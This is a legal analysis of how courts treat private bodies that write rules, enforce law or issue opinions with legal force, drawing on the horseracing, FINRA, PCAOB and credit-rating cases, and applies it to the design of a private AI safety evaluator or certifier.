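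The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at first had limited power over the rules a private body wrote for horseracing. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 (HISA) replaced differing state rules on doping and racetrack safety with national ones. A private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, writes the rules. The FTC publishes each proposal for comment and has 60 days to approve or disapprove it. Congress copied the model used in securities regulation but did not give the FTC the Securities and Exchange Commission's general power to change the private body's rules. The FTC had to approve any proposal consistent with the Act and could only recommend changes.

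That omission soon affected the FTC's review of the Authority's proposed rules on which horseshoes were permitted in races. When some commenters objected to the rules, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held the rule-making scheme unconstitutional, reasoning that an agency that cannot review a private body's policy choices is not really supervising that body.

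### What the 2022 amendment changed

Congress amended the Act the next month to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, under a provision modeled on the securities law. The FTC must first give notice and take comments, as it does for its own regulations. On January 3, 2023, within a week of the amendment, the FTC ratified its earlier approvals and explained that it could now make its own policy choices.

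The amendment did not change the test for approving a new proposal. The FTC must still approve a proposal that is consistent with the Act and with the applicable rules it has already approved. But the FTC can now change those rules, and so change what a proposal must be consistent with. If the FTC thinks a certain horseshoe is dangerous, it can write a rule against it, and it then does not have to approve a proposal from the Authority that allows that horseshoe.

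The racehorse owners and trainers who had brought the case, along with the state of Texas, argued that this was not enough. Their best argument was that the FTC's new power covers rules the Authority has already "promulgated", so a bad rule might bind people for months while the agency worked on a replacement. Judge Duncan replied that the FTC could prevent this by postponing when new rules take effect, with an emergency rule if necessary. He added that anyone actually harmed by such a gap could sue over that particular rule. The challengers were attacking the law as written, so they had to show that it could never operate validly.

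This is a reasonable answer to that kind of challenge, but it assumes that the FTC will notice the defect before it approves the rule. If the FTC notices only afterward, the rule will bind people until the agency repairs the defect.

Texas also pointed out that the FTC does not appoint the Authority's board or approve its budget, whereas the FCC does both for its administrator. Duncan considered the final say over the rules' content far more important. If other courts agree, an agency will not need to control a private body's management to use its draft rules.

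The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended rule-making scheme in 2023, and the Fifth and Eighth Circuits did so in 2024. The Supreme Court at first refused to hear the Sixth Circuit case, but on June 30, 2025, three days after the phone-bill decision, it sent the case back for reconsideration (SCOTUSblog, *Oklahoma v. United States*). It also sent back the other two cases.

In the second round of litigation, the courts have so far accepted the rule-making scheme again. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law on December 17, 2025. TDN's *Sixth Circuit Affirms HISA's Constitutionality A Second Time* quotes the court's explanation that the phone-bill scheme survived because the FCC kept final "decision-making authority". The Fifth Circuit reissued its decision on June 11, 2026, again accepting the rule-making scheme but rejecting the Authority's enforcement powers, on which the two courts disagree. FBT Gibbons'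 *Off to the Races* (2026) reviewed the litigation in July, before the Eighth Circuit had ruled again, and concluded that the rule-making question appeared settled for now.

The Supreme Court could still reopen the question. In May 2026, Oklahoma and its allies asked it to review the Sixth Circuit's decision (Supreme Court docket, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026). The federal government responded on August 28. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC. That description uses the language of the 1940 coal case, and it fits the rule-making provisions better than it would have before the amendment.

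### Whether a rubber stamp is enough

A private body's rules are safe from this kind of challenge only if the supervising agency has formal power to approve, reject or change them on their merits, and the private body cannot veto the agency's choice. It is less clear whether the agency must also make real use of this power or may approve every draft without reading it closely.

The phone-bill challengers accused the FCC of doing roughly that. The Supreme Court said it was enough that the figures could not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given", however often the FCC had revised them. Few revisions might mean that the agency is not paying attention, but the Court explained that there could be other reasons. Former FCC commissioners had told the Court that the administrator shares its projections informally before submitting them, so disagreements may be settled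 before the formal submission. An adviser with a narrow task may also give the agency little to disagree with.

This strongly supports the view that rubber-stamp approval satisfies the Constitution. The main argument for reading it more narrowly is that the administrator was estimating the cost of programs whose terms the FCC had already fixed. A court could decide that a private body that makes real policy choices needs closer supervision. The 1940 coal case weakens this argument, because the boards there did more than clerical work. They proposed prices for a whole industry, and the Court did not ask how often the commission had rejected their proposals.

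Hammond objected in 2016 that the constitutionality of self-regulation rested entirely on the mere existence of agency oversight, and that the private nondelegation doctrine offered no real check. Part of this objection is now outdated, because the Fifth Circuit's 2022 decision forced Congress to change a statute within weeks. But that case was about the powers the FTC had by statute, so Hammond's complaint about how agencies use their powers still stands.

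Ordinary administrative law gives some protection against an agency approving a private body's rules without examining them. The agency has to give reasons for its approval, and a court can reject an approval that merely repeats the private body's case. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit sent back the SEC's approval of a plan by the Options Clearing Corporation, a private clearing house, to raise capital from the exchanges that owned it and pay them dividends. The court did so because the SEC had relied on the clearing house's analysis without examining it properly. The SEC reconsidered the plan and rejected it in 2019.

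In a more recent example, from horse racing, the Authority based its fees partly on the prize money at each track, over significant objections from the industry. The racetrack company Churchill Downs sued after receiving a bill for about $2 million, and in April 2026 a federal district court in Kentucky found the formula arbitrary, as FBT Gibbons reports. The Authority now bases its fees on the number of horses that start in races.

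So a private rule with only token approval may survive a constitutional challenge and still be struck down in court for lack of a good explanation. This protection depends on someone having the money and motive to sue. It also works better against a harsh rule than a lax one, since companies that benefit from a lax rule will not challenge it.

Some lawyers question the doctrine as too strict, others as too lenient. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the phone-bill decision in full, wrote separately that nothing in the Constitution's text appears to support a general ban on private delegation. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law on this ground since 1936. Writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates against government regulation, Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that SEC supervision does not make even FINRA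 constitutional. In his view, FINRA's officials exercise executive power, so the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, or in some cases a court or department head, to appoint them.

The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument about the horse-racing Authority, holding that the clause did not apply because the Authority was a private company. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware before the Act passed, and the government does not choose its directors. This reasoning complicates the design of an AI standards body. Letting an agency appoint the board helps show that the body is subordinate to the agency. But if Congress also creates the body by statute for a public purpose, a court may treat it as part of the government, as happened with Amtrak, and its directors may then have to be appointed as the Constitution requires.

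### An example: lowering a danger threshold

In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Kevin Frazier warns that advocates of audited self-regulation for AI may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers. Those barriers depend on details that can look minor in a proposal. Suppose a private body gives every new model 100 questions about making dangerous pathogens and classifies a model as dangerous if it answers at least 60 correctly. After new research, the body decides 60 is too lenient and lowers the threshold to 40. A developer is about to release a model that scored 50.

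If no law refers to the test, the new threshold is only advice, and the developer may release the model. The private nondelegation doctrine does not apply because the body has used no government power. This is true even if the threshold is not sensible or the people who chose it have a conflict of interest.

The body's published threshold would become binding if a statute banned the release of any model above whatever threshold the body currently publishes. The body could then take a model off the market by lowering the threshold on its website. The horsemen raised a similar concern, that the Authority would avoid FTC review by issuing "guidance". Duncan answered that the Authority's guidance has no legal force and that the FTC can review it anyway. Under such a statute the threshold would have legal force, and an AI law might not provide for agency review.

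Now suppose that the threshold is a binding rule and that any change needs an agency's approval. The agency agrees that 60 is too high but thinks that 50 would be better than 40. What it can do about this depends on which of the existing arrangements Congress has copied:

| Model for the agency's powers | What the agency can do about the proposed 40 | Can it put 50 into force itself? |
|---|---|---|
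| SEC over FINRA | Approve it if it is consistent with the statute, otherwise reject it | Yes, after notice and comment |
| FERC over NERC | Approve it, or send it back as unreasonable | No, but it can order a new proposal |
| FTC over HISA before the amendment | Approve it if it is consistent with the statute, even if the number seems wrong | No, it can only recommend 50 |
| FTC over HISA since the amendment | Approve it if it is consistent with the statute and the agency's approved rules | Yes, after notice and comment |

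A statute that tells the body to identify "dangerous" models would probably be consistent with 40, 50 or 60. Under the original horse-racing law, the agency would therefore have had to accept 40, and the private body would have made the decision. The Fifth Circuit objected to this. The SEC's powers and the FTC's current ones avoid the problem. FERC's powers probably do too, since FERC can refuse a number it thinks is wrong. But the threshold stays at 60 until the private body proposes something acceptable, so a body that preferred 60 could delay the change for a while.

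Agency approval matters most if developers help to run the body. Suppose the companies voting for 40 all have models that score about 30, and their main competitor has the model that scores 50. This would be close to the 1936 coal case if no agency reviewed the change, and more like the 1940 case if one did, though the competitor could still argue that the process was unfair. The horse-racing law survived such a claim partly because it bars people with financial interests in the industry from the board's independent seats and other key positions. An evaluator that takes no money from developers would start in a better position against such a claim.

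The agency would also have to explain why it accepted 40 questions as the threshold. If it simply cited the body's report, the developer could rely on the clearing-house case and ask a court to send the approval back to the agency. The agency would need at least one or two people who understood the test well enough to explain why a model that answers 40 questions is dangerous.

Finally, suppose the new threshold binds developers on the day the body files it, and the agency then has 60 days to suspend it. FINRA can already put fees and interpretations of existing rules into effect this way. This speed would be useful for AI because a dangerous ability might come to light a week before a release. But the model that scored 50 would be unlawful to sell from the first day, before any official had looked at the change. This arrangement is the weakest legally, because the threshold would take effect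 without the agency's approval, and the private recommendations allowed in the phone-bill decision could not.

Supporters could reply that the agency can cancel the rule at any time, and that similar shortcuts have existed in securities regulation for decades. The Sixth Circuit's first horse-racing decision gives them a little support because it relied heavily on the FTC's power to change rules later. But the FTC must approve each of the Authority's rules before it takes effect. According to Duncan, the older decisions upholding the securities system also rested largely on the SEC's approval of proposed rules and its power to write its own. No decision discussed here settles whether a private body could impose a major safety rule before it is reviewed.

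Congress could get most of the speed without taking that risk. It could let an agency official approve an urgent change on the day it arrives, with a full review to follow. Under the phone-bill decision, even a hasty signature should count as agency approval, so the constitutional requirement may be easy to meet. Or the agency could decide in advance how to calculate the threshold, for example by tying it to the score of a typical biology graduate, and leave the private body to run the tests and report the number. The body would then do much the same job as the company that supplies the figures for the phone charge.

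## Private investigation, punishment and exclusion from a market

A private body that enforces rules picks out one company, searches its records and decides whether the company has done wrong. Courts are stricter about this than about private rule-drafting, mainly because an agency can review a draft rule before anyone has to obey it, while a company that loses its right to trade may be bankrupt before an official reviews its case.

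American law has long treated individual cases differently from general measures. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver had to hear landowners before charging each of them for paving a street. In 1915 it let Colorado raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing anyone. People affected by a general measure are numerous and can complain to their politicians, whereas a company accused of misconduct is usually on its own and the disputed facts are specific to it.

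Enforcement also involves choices that leave an agency little to review. If a private body punishes one AI developer and ignores a competitor that did the same thing, the competitor has no penalty to appeal, and the agency may never hear of its case.

### How FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities

Alpine Securities is a Salt Lake City firm that processes trades in the shares of very small companies. FINRA filed a complaint against it in 2019, partly over a new monthly account fee of $5,000. FINRA accused Alpine of taking more than $54.5 million from customers through excessive fees and misuse of funds, according to Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*. In March 2022 a FINRA hearing panel found against the firm. It ordered Alpine's expulsion, more than $2.3 million in restitution and an end to the violations.

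Alpine's internal appeal suspended the expulsion but not the cease-and-desist order. In April 2023 FINRA accused the firm of violating that order more than 35,000 times and charging over $4 million in improper fees and commissions, as AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* recounts. FINRA then opened an expedited proceeding to expel Alpine.

In an expedited case, a single hearing officer or panel could order the expulsion. Alpine would have had no right to appeal within FINRA, although a committee there could choose to review the decision, and an appeal to the SEC would not have delayed the expulsion. FINRA's ordinary disciplinary rules had a similar gap. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), an appeal to the SEC automatically paused most sanctions, but not a bar or an expulsion, which could end a career or a business.

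Alpine had already sued FINRA in October 2022, and it now asked the federal district court in Washington to stop the expedited case. Judge Beryl Howell refused. The D.C. Circuit temporarily blocked the expulsion in July 2023 and issued a preliminary ruling in November 2024. The judges considered whether Alpine was likely to win in the end and whether it would meanwhile suffer harm that no later judgment could repair, without finally deciding whether FINRA had violated the Constitution.

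Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the majority, concluded that Alpine had met both tests for immediate expulsion. Without its FINRA membership, Alpine would probably have collapsed before the SEC reached a decision. It could have asked the SEC to pause the expulsion, but the SEC could have refused without fully examining the case. The private nondelegation doctrine requires a private body to be subordinate to the government, and a body that can do this much damage before the government reviews the merits probably is not. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or the time for requesting a review had expired.

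The majority let the expedited proceeding continue. Alpine argued that merely having to appear before an unlawful tribunal was an irreparable injury, and relied on a 2023 Supreme Court decision with similar language. Millett read that decision as being about when a district court may hear such a complaint. With immediate expulsion ruled out, Alpine had not shown that taking part would harm it irreparably. The majority therefore left open whether FINRA's officials need a constitutional appointment and whether FINRA may prosecute firms at all. It also distinguished expulsion from lesser sanctions, so FINRA could keep imposing fines.

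Judge Justin Walker agreed about the expulsion but dissented in part because he would have stopped the whole proceeding. In his view, investigating and prosecuting companies under federal law is executive work, which FINRA probably may not do without closer government control. Under the majority's approach, a private body that evaluates AI could collect evidence against a developer and argue for a penalty, as long as an agency reviewed any exclusion before it took effect. Under Walker's approach, the developer could object as soon as the body demanded its records.

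### What happened after the injunction

In its petition to the Supreme Court, Alpine Securities (2025) asked the justices to decide both the irreparable injury question and the broader question of FINRA's power. Chief Justice John Roberts refused emergency relief in March 2025, and less than two weeks later FINRA's internal appeals council decided the older, ordinary case. It expelled Alpine but cut restitution to about $802,000, as ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Orders Firm Expelled After Chief Justice Denies Emergency Claim* (2025) reports. That was roughly a third of what the hearing panel had ordered, so even an internal review can change a penalty considerably.

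The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case on June 2, 2025, and FINRA filed a rule change the same day. An expulsion now takes effect only after the SEC completes its review, or after 30 days pass without a request for one. The same applies if FINRA cancels a firm's membership or refuses to let a disqualified firm stay. A firm that ignores the charges or skips FINRA's internal appeal does not get this protection, and neither do individual brokers. FINRA (2025) also proposed giving people who face other immediate sanctions time to ask for a pause.

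Individuals therefore still have less protection than firms, although the people FINRA bars far outnumber the firms it expels. In an earlier case, a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., declined to treat an individual's situation like Alpine's because the harm was "less severe and less imminent" than a firm's expulsion, which the judge called "the corporate death penalty". A barred broker might reasonably disagree that the harm is less severe.

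The litigation also affected other firms. In 2021 the SEC refused to pause the expulsion of DreamFunded Marketplace, a crowdfunding platform, but it has since granted the pause because of a later court ruling, according to Investment Executive's *SEC reverses stay decision*. Alpine appealed its own expulsion to the SEC, which received its brief in July 2025 (Alpine Securities, 2025). The expedited case had also resumed, and in May 2025 a hearing officer put off ruling on Alpine's request to dismiss it (FINRA, *Order Deferring Ruling on Alpine Securities Corporation's Motion for Dismissal*, 2025).

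On April 23, 2026, Howell dismissed Alpine's constitutional lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private organization subordinate to the SEC, and wrote that it is the SEC that excludes firms from the market and may do so "upon FINRA's recommendation". Her description fits FINRA's expulsion powers since the 2025 rule change better than the powers Alpine originally challenged. One of Alpine's lawyers said the firm would appeal to the D.C. Circuit, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

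The same article quotes Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in other cases, who calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because the agency works from a record FINRA built. Kennedy's clients benefit if courts agree, and the SEC does decide afresh. Still, the objection would be serious for AI evaluation. An agency that read only an evaluator's report could not tell whether the evaluator had used a misleading prompt or scored an answer wrongly. It would need the test materials and the ability to rerun some of the tests.

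Even a partly successful appeal can come too late to help. Law360's *SEC Scraps Broker's Fine But Backs Trade-Clearing Ban* reports that the SEC canceled a brokerage's fine but upheld its exclusion by the largest American clearing agency, which completes trades between brokers. The brokerage was already defunct by then.

### The disagreement over horse racing

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body, can subpoena records, search stables and offices, fine or suspend people, and ask a court for an injunction. Someone it punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge at the FTC and then to the commissioners, who can decide the case afresh. An appeal does not automatically pause the punishment.

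The Sixth Circuit upheld these powers in 2023. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton reasoned that the FTC makes the final decision on each penalty and that, since the 2022 amendment, it can write rules controlling how the Authority enforces the law. For example, it could require the Authority to get permission before issuing a subpoena. The challengers attacked the statute as a whole, so it was enough that the FTC could supervise enforcement in this way. The Eighth Circuit reached the same result in 2024, over a partial dissent.

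The Fifth Circuit disagreed in 2024. Judge Duncan wrote that the Act let the Authority decide on its own whom to investigate, search, charge and sue. The FTC could review a final penalty, but it had no part in those earlier decisions and might never see a case that the Authority dropped. Duncan rejected the argument about the FTC's rules because Congress had assigned enforcement to the Authority, and an agency cannot rewrite a statute by regulation. He distinguished securities law, where the SEC can enforce the law itself and can take enforcement duties away from FINRA.

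Duncan's account fits how an investigation affects the person investigated. If the Authority searches a trainer's stable, a later FTC decision cannot undo the search. Sutton's argument is stronger against a challenge to the whole statute, because the FTC would have a chance to fix the problem before a court strikes the law down. But the argument depends on the FTC having the legal power to fix it, and the two judges disagree about whether the statute grants that power.

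Neither the Fifth nor the Sixth Circuit changed its position on enforcement after the Supreme Court sent the cases back in 2025. The phone-bill decision offered little guidance on punishment, because the private company in that case only estimated costs and revenue. Appeals courts therefore still treat the same powers as valid in Kentucky and unconstitutional in Texas. Oklahoma's petition gives the Supreme Court a chance to settle the disagreement.

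To satisfy both the Fifth and the D.C. Circuits, Congress would have to let an agency control an AI body's investigations from the start and review any exclusion before it took effect. Even that might not satisfy a judge who agreed with Walker.

### Whether members agreed to be punished

FINRA has traditionally answered constitutional objections by saying that its members joined voluntarily. Carlton Fields' *Against All Odds Alpine Wins Important Injunction* compares expulsion, on that view, to being thrown out of a country club for cheating at poker. Private associations have always disciplined their members. López-Bermúdez accepts consent as a basis for internal discipline but not for expulsion, and would not extend it to enforcing federal law against non-members.

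Eric Smith founded a financial firm but never registered with FINRA, so it was hard to argue that he had consented to its authority. The Sixth Circuit held in 2026 that FINRA could discipline him anyway, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). If FINRA can punish someone who never registered, its power must come at least partly from statute. Howell emphasized that brokers set up FINRA's predecessor privately in 1939, but membership was optional then.

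Consent also cannot cure every constitutional defect. A company can usually waive its own right to a jury, but it cannot authorize a private body to use government power, because the limits on that power also protect the public. The Supreme Court held similarly in 1986 that parties to a case cannot waive limits that protect the structure of government.

The consent argument is therefore strong for an AI developer that hires an evaluator by choice and weak for one that needs the evaluator's certificate to release a model.

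### Who appoints and removes the enforcers

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. Congress called the board a private nonprofit, which allowed it to pay far more than the government does. Its chairman earned $673,000 when the Supreme Court considered its structure in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010). But the SEC appointed the board's members, and both sides in the case agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

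The SEC could remove a board member only for serious misconduct, and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection and let the rest of the law stand. The SEC used this freedom in 2021 to remove the board's chairman, William Duhnke, a few months after a change of president.

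A board like this would be a relatively safe legal model for an AI body with powers to punish. Congress could let an agency choose and dismiss the body's members while still allowing salaries that compete with those at AI companies. But the body would lose much of the independence from elected politicians that makes private evaluators attractive.

The Court distinguished the accounting board from private self-regulatory organizations, which the government does not create or appoint. Howell likewise held that the Appointments Clause does not apply to FINRA. The D.C. Circuit could reconsider that holding in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, a challenge to FINRA penalties. In a July brief, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) urged the court to cancel the SEC order upholding the penalties.

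*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns control of the supervising agency. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025 without citing a cause the statute recognized. The Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect that September while it considered whether Congress may protect commissioners from such dismissals. If the president can dismiss an agency's leaders at will, voters know whom to blame for the agency's decisions about a private AI body, but the president could also press the agency to approve penalties against one developer and spare another.

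### The right to a jury

The SEC accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors in two funds that held $24 million. The agency tried the case before its own judge and imposed a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that Jarkesy had a right to a jury in federal court, because the SEC wanted to punish him with a money penalty for conduct that closely resembled traditional fraud. The Court left in place a 1977 decision allowing the government to fine employers without a jury trial for unsafe workplaces.

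A fine on an AI developer could resemble either case. If the developer lied to an evaluator about its safeguards, the charge would look like fraud, and the argument for a jury trial would be strong. If it released a model that scored above a legal danger threshold, the government would compare the fine to one for an unsafe workplace. Withdrawing a certificate may be the most damaging sanction, but *Jarkesy* helps developers least there because withdrawal is not a money penalty.

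Courts have not settled how *Jarkesy* applies when a private body imposes the fine and an agency reviews it. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Howell held her court had no jurisdiction over Alpine's jury claim, which had to go directly to an appeals court. In Smith's case, the Sixth Circuit ruled for the regulators but raised doubts about trying such cases without a jury.

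The federal right to a jury in civil cases does not bind the states, but state constitutions have their own guarantees. Pennsylvania's highest court has agreed to hear a challenge like Jarkesy's to the state's in-house securities cases, and at least two other state supreme courts had already taken similar challenges, according to Law360's *Pa. Justices To Hear Jarkesy-Like Appeal Of Securities Fine*. A state that let a private AI body impose fines could face the same argument.

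### Competitors as judges

In the 1970s Alabama's optometry board tried to revoke the licenses of optometrists who worked for a chain of stores. The board's members were all independent optometrists who stood to gain customers if the chain lost its staff. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled that this financial interest disqualified them. Six years later, the Court let Texas reserve most seats on its optometry board for members of a professional association that excluded optometrists like the one who had challenged the law. It added that he would still have a right to an impartial hearing if the board brought a case against him. Competitors may therefore have more influence over general rules than over the punishment of a rival.

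These cases involved state boards, and due process limits only the government and those acting for it. Howell rejected Alpine's due process claim because she did not consider FINRA's disciplinary proceedings to be state action, although the SEC's decisions to confirm or enforce their results are state action. Other people accused by FINRA still raise the issue. In FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026), a respondent alleged that FINRA's structure made its adjudicators biased, and had to make that argument to FINRA's own hearing office.

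The problem would be worse in AI because the industry is concentrated. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can look for panelists who do not compete directly with the accused. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so almost any panel drawn from them would include a direct competitor. Excluding developers from the panel would help, but independent evaluators can be rivals too. If a committee of evaluators could revoke another evaluator's accreditation, its members might take on that evaluator's clients.

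### When a certificate disappears

Suppose the law forbids the release of a frontier model without a safety certificate from a private body. The body certifies a model that the developer plans to release on June 15. On June 8 the body's testers get around the model's safeguards and obtain detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. The body withdraws the certificate that day. The developer replies that the testers used special access and that no customer could reproduce the result.

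If the withdrawal takes effect at once, releasing the model becomes unlawful on June 8. Suppose an appeal to the agency takes 26 weeks, and each week of delay after the planned release costs the developer $50 million. If the developer wins in December, it will have lost 25 weeks of sales, or $1.25 billion, and its competitors may have taken its customers. This is close to the arrangement the D.C. Circuit found probably unconstitutional in Alpine's case. A large developer with other products might survive the delay, so its claim would be weaker than Alpine's and much weaker than that of a startup with only one model.

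Suppose the withdrawal takes effect only on June 18, after the agency has had ten days to review it. The developer could lawfully release the model three days earlier, and if it published the model's weights, nobody could recall them. The law could freeze the release during the review, but the private body could then briefly block it before any official had acted. A three-day delay would cost about $21 million, far less than an expulsion, and none of these decisions settles whether a freeze that short is valid.

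The law would also have to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the certificate were withdrawn automatically on June 18, the agency would have had an opportunity to review the case but would not have reviewed it. The D.C. Circuit's order protected Alpine until the SEC had completed its review, provided Alpine requested one in time, so an automatic withdrawal would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

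Under the third arrangement, the private body can only send its evidence to the agency with a recommendation. The certificate remains valid until an official signs an order, so the agency decides whether to exclude the model. The agency can still act quickly. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago law that let health inspectors seize spoiled food before the owner had a hearing. An official with emergency powers, such as those in the proposed FRONTIER Act, could stop the release on June 8 and hear the developer a few days later.

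| When the withdrawal takes effect | What an official has done by then | Main legal risk | Main practical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, with a later appeal | Nothing | Resembles the expulsion that the D.C. Circuit blocked | A mistaken finding keeps a safe model off the market for months |
| After ten days of agency review | Examined the case, if the agency meets its deadline | Automatic withdrawal if the agency does nothing | The developer releases the model before the review ends |
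| Only by agency order | Made the decision | An order with poor reasons or an unfair hearing | The agency acts too slowly or signs without understanding the test |

The third arrangement is the safest legally and, with an emergency power, can be as fast as the first. But it needs an official on duty who can judge the evidence on June 8. In Alpine's case, a delay meant that customers might pay more improper fees, which the firm could in principle refund. A delay over a dangerous model could do irreversible harm.

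The Cato Institute essay suggests that Congress decide in advance whether a developer may release a model under temporary safeguards while appealing. In this example, the agency could allow sales to vetted customers, with biology questions blocked. That would reduce the developer's losses if the testers were wrong and the danger if they were right, provided the temporary safeguards worked better than the original ones.

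Delaying the legal effect would not protect the developer from publicity. If the private body announced its finding on June 8, customers might leave before the agency decided anything. Two brokerages made a related complaint when they sued FINRA in April 2026, alleging that a single filing had started a chain reaction that shut them out (InvestmentNews, *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution*, 2026). But keeping the finding secret would leave people who already used the model unaware of the danger.

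The private body might also avoid the agency by issuing certificates that last only 90 days and refusing to renew them instead of withdrawing them. FINRA's 2025 rule change covers a similar situation by delaying the refusal of a disqualified firm's application to remain a member. An AI law would need to treat a refusal to renew like a withdrawal.

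## How private opinions and certificates acquire legal force

A private body's opinion gains legal force when a law attaches consequences to it, even if the body itself cannot punish anyone. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies could not fine a borrower or close a bank, but federal rules used their ratings to set how much capital a firm needed and which bonds a fund could buy. A downgrade could therefore hurt as much as a penalty. Governments have given similar force to private accounting standards, the judgments of aircraft makers' own engineers, and certificates that European companies buy from private inspectors.

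### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The safest bonds get AAA, and bonds rated BBB or better count as "investment grade". Investors had used ratings for decades before the SEC wrote them into its net capital rule in 1975. The rule makes broker-dealers keep enough money to pay their customers if they fail. It discounts the value of the securities a firm owns, since the firm might have to sell them at a loss, and the SEC wanted a smaller discount for safer bonds. It relied on the grades of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" rather than judging the bonds itself.

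The SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005) explains that the SEC adopted the term solely for the net capital rule and never defined it. SEC staff accepted Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, then four more agencies by 2000. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes this approach as "we know it when we see it". Even in the 1970s, some SEC staff privately doubted the ratings and would have preferred market prices.

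Suppose a broker-dealer owned $10 million of seven-year corporate bonds. Under a later version of the rule, it deducted 7% of their value ($700,000) from its capital if two accepted agencies rated them investment grade, and generally 15% ($1.5 million) otherwise. A downgrade could therefore require the firm to find another $800,000 of capital, even though no official had looked at the bonds.

Other lawmakers then adopted the SEC's list of rating agencies. By 2005, according to the SEC, federal and state laws, other regulators' rules, foreign rules and private contracts all used those agencies' ratings as benchmarks. The SEC limited money market funds mostly to highly rated debt, and in 1989 Congress barred savings and loan associations from buying bonds below investment grade. Many borrowers now needed a rating even if their investors had no faith in it, because some of those investors could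 not buy unrated bonds.

Credit rating agencies argued that a rating was only an opinion, which the First Amendment protected like a newspaper editorial. Courts often agreed. In 1993 Moody's published an unfavorable comment on bonds that a Colorado school district was selling, though the district had not hired it. The district had to offer a higher interest rate, and it sued. A federal appeals court ruled for Moody's in 1999 because the comment was an opinion that nobody could prove false. But in 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to extend this protection to ratings that the agencies had shared with a select group of investors.

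The argument that ratings are protected opinions makes sense when investors can ignore them. It is much weaker when a rating determines how much capital a firm must hold, but the law protected the agencies as commentators even as it gave them a regulator's influence. The agencies had kept Enron at investment grade until four days before it went bankrupt, and in 2006 Congress responded by creating a registration system for them. However, the same Act barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

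Before the 2008 crisis, credit rating agencies gave AAA ratings to many securities built from home loans and later cut many of them below investment grade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress to investigate the crash, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that grade. The bank that assembled a security chose the agency and paid for the rating, so it could switch to an agency willing to give a higher one.

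Issuers usually paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds too, but those ratings reportedly did not have the same problems, probably in part because the agencies had decades of data on corporate defaults and very little on the new securities. The new business also came from a small number of banks, each a valuable client. AI evaluators similarly have a new product to judge, and a handful of large developers could supply most of their work.

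### Taking ratings out of the rules

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried to improve credit rating agencies and to reduce the legal weight of their ratings. The UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* describes section 939A, which required every federal agency to find the regulations in which it relied on ratings, remove the references and substitute a standard of creditworthiness that it considered appropriate.

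In December 2013, the SEC removed credit ratings from several rules (SEC, 2013), including the net capital rule (Mondaq, *SEC Removes References to NRSRO Ratings*). Broker-dealers now decide for themselves, under written procedures, whether a bond carries only minimal credit risk. The SEC's *Removal of References to Credit Ratings From Regulation M* (2023) removed ratings from a rule against manipulating prices during a securities offering. One exception to that rule, which used to depend on an investment-grade rating, now depends on whether a statistical model estimates the issuer's chance of default at less than 0.055%.

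These substitutes have weaknesses. A broker-dealer that judges its own bonds has a reason to be optimistic and may still consult ratings, and a model can be wrong. But the SEC can examine a firm's procedures and object to them, while it is not allowed to object to the substance of a rating. The market has changed less than the rules. As of March 2024, the three largest rating agencies still earned 91% of the industry's revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service.

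Dodd-Frank also exposed the agencies to greater liability if issuers quoted their ratings in offering documents, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules still required those documents to disclose the ratings for some asset-backed bonds, which meant issuers could not sell the bonds to the public. SEC staff suspended the requirement the day after the president signed the Act. If a law requires a private opinion, those who supply it can stop a market by declining to give one. An AI law that required a certificate would carry the same risk if evaluators could not get insurance or decided that a particular model was too risky to judge.

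### Accounting standards and the power to override them

American public companies follow accounting standards that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private organization, has written since 1973. Congress gave the SEC the power to set these standards in the 1930s, but the SEC has mostly left the work to accountants. It recognizes FASB's standards as authoritative, and under its regulations it presumes that financial statements that depart from accepted principles are misleading. The SEC can therefore punish a company for ignoring FASB's standards, although FASB itself cannot.

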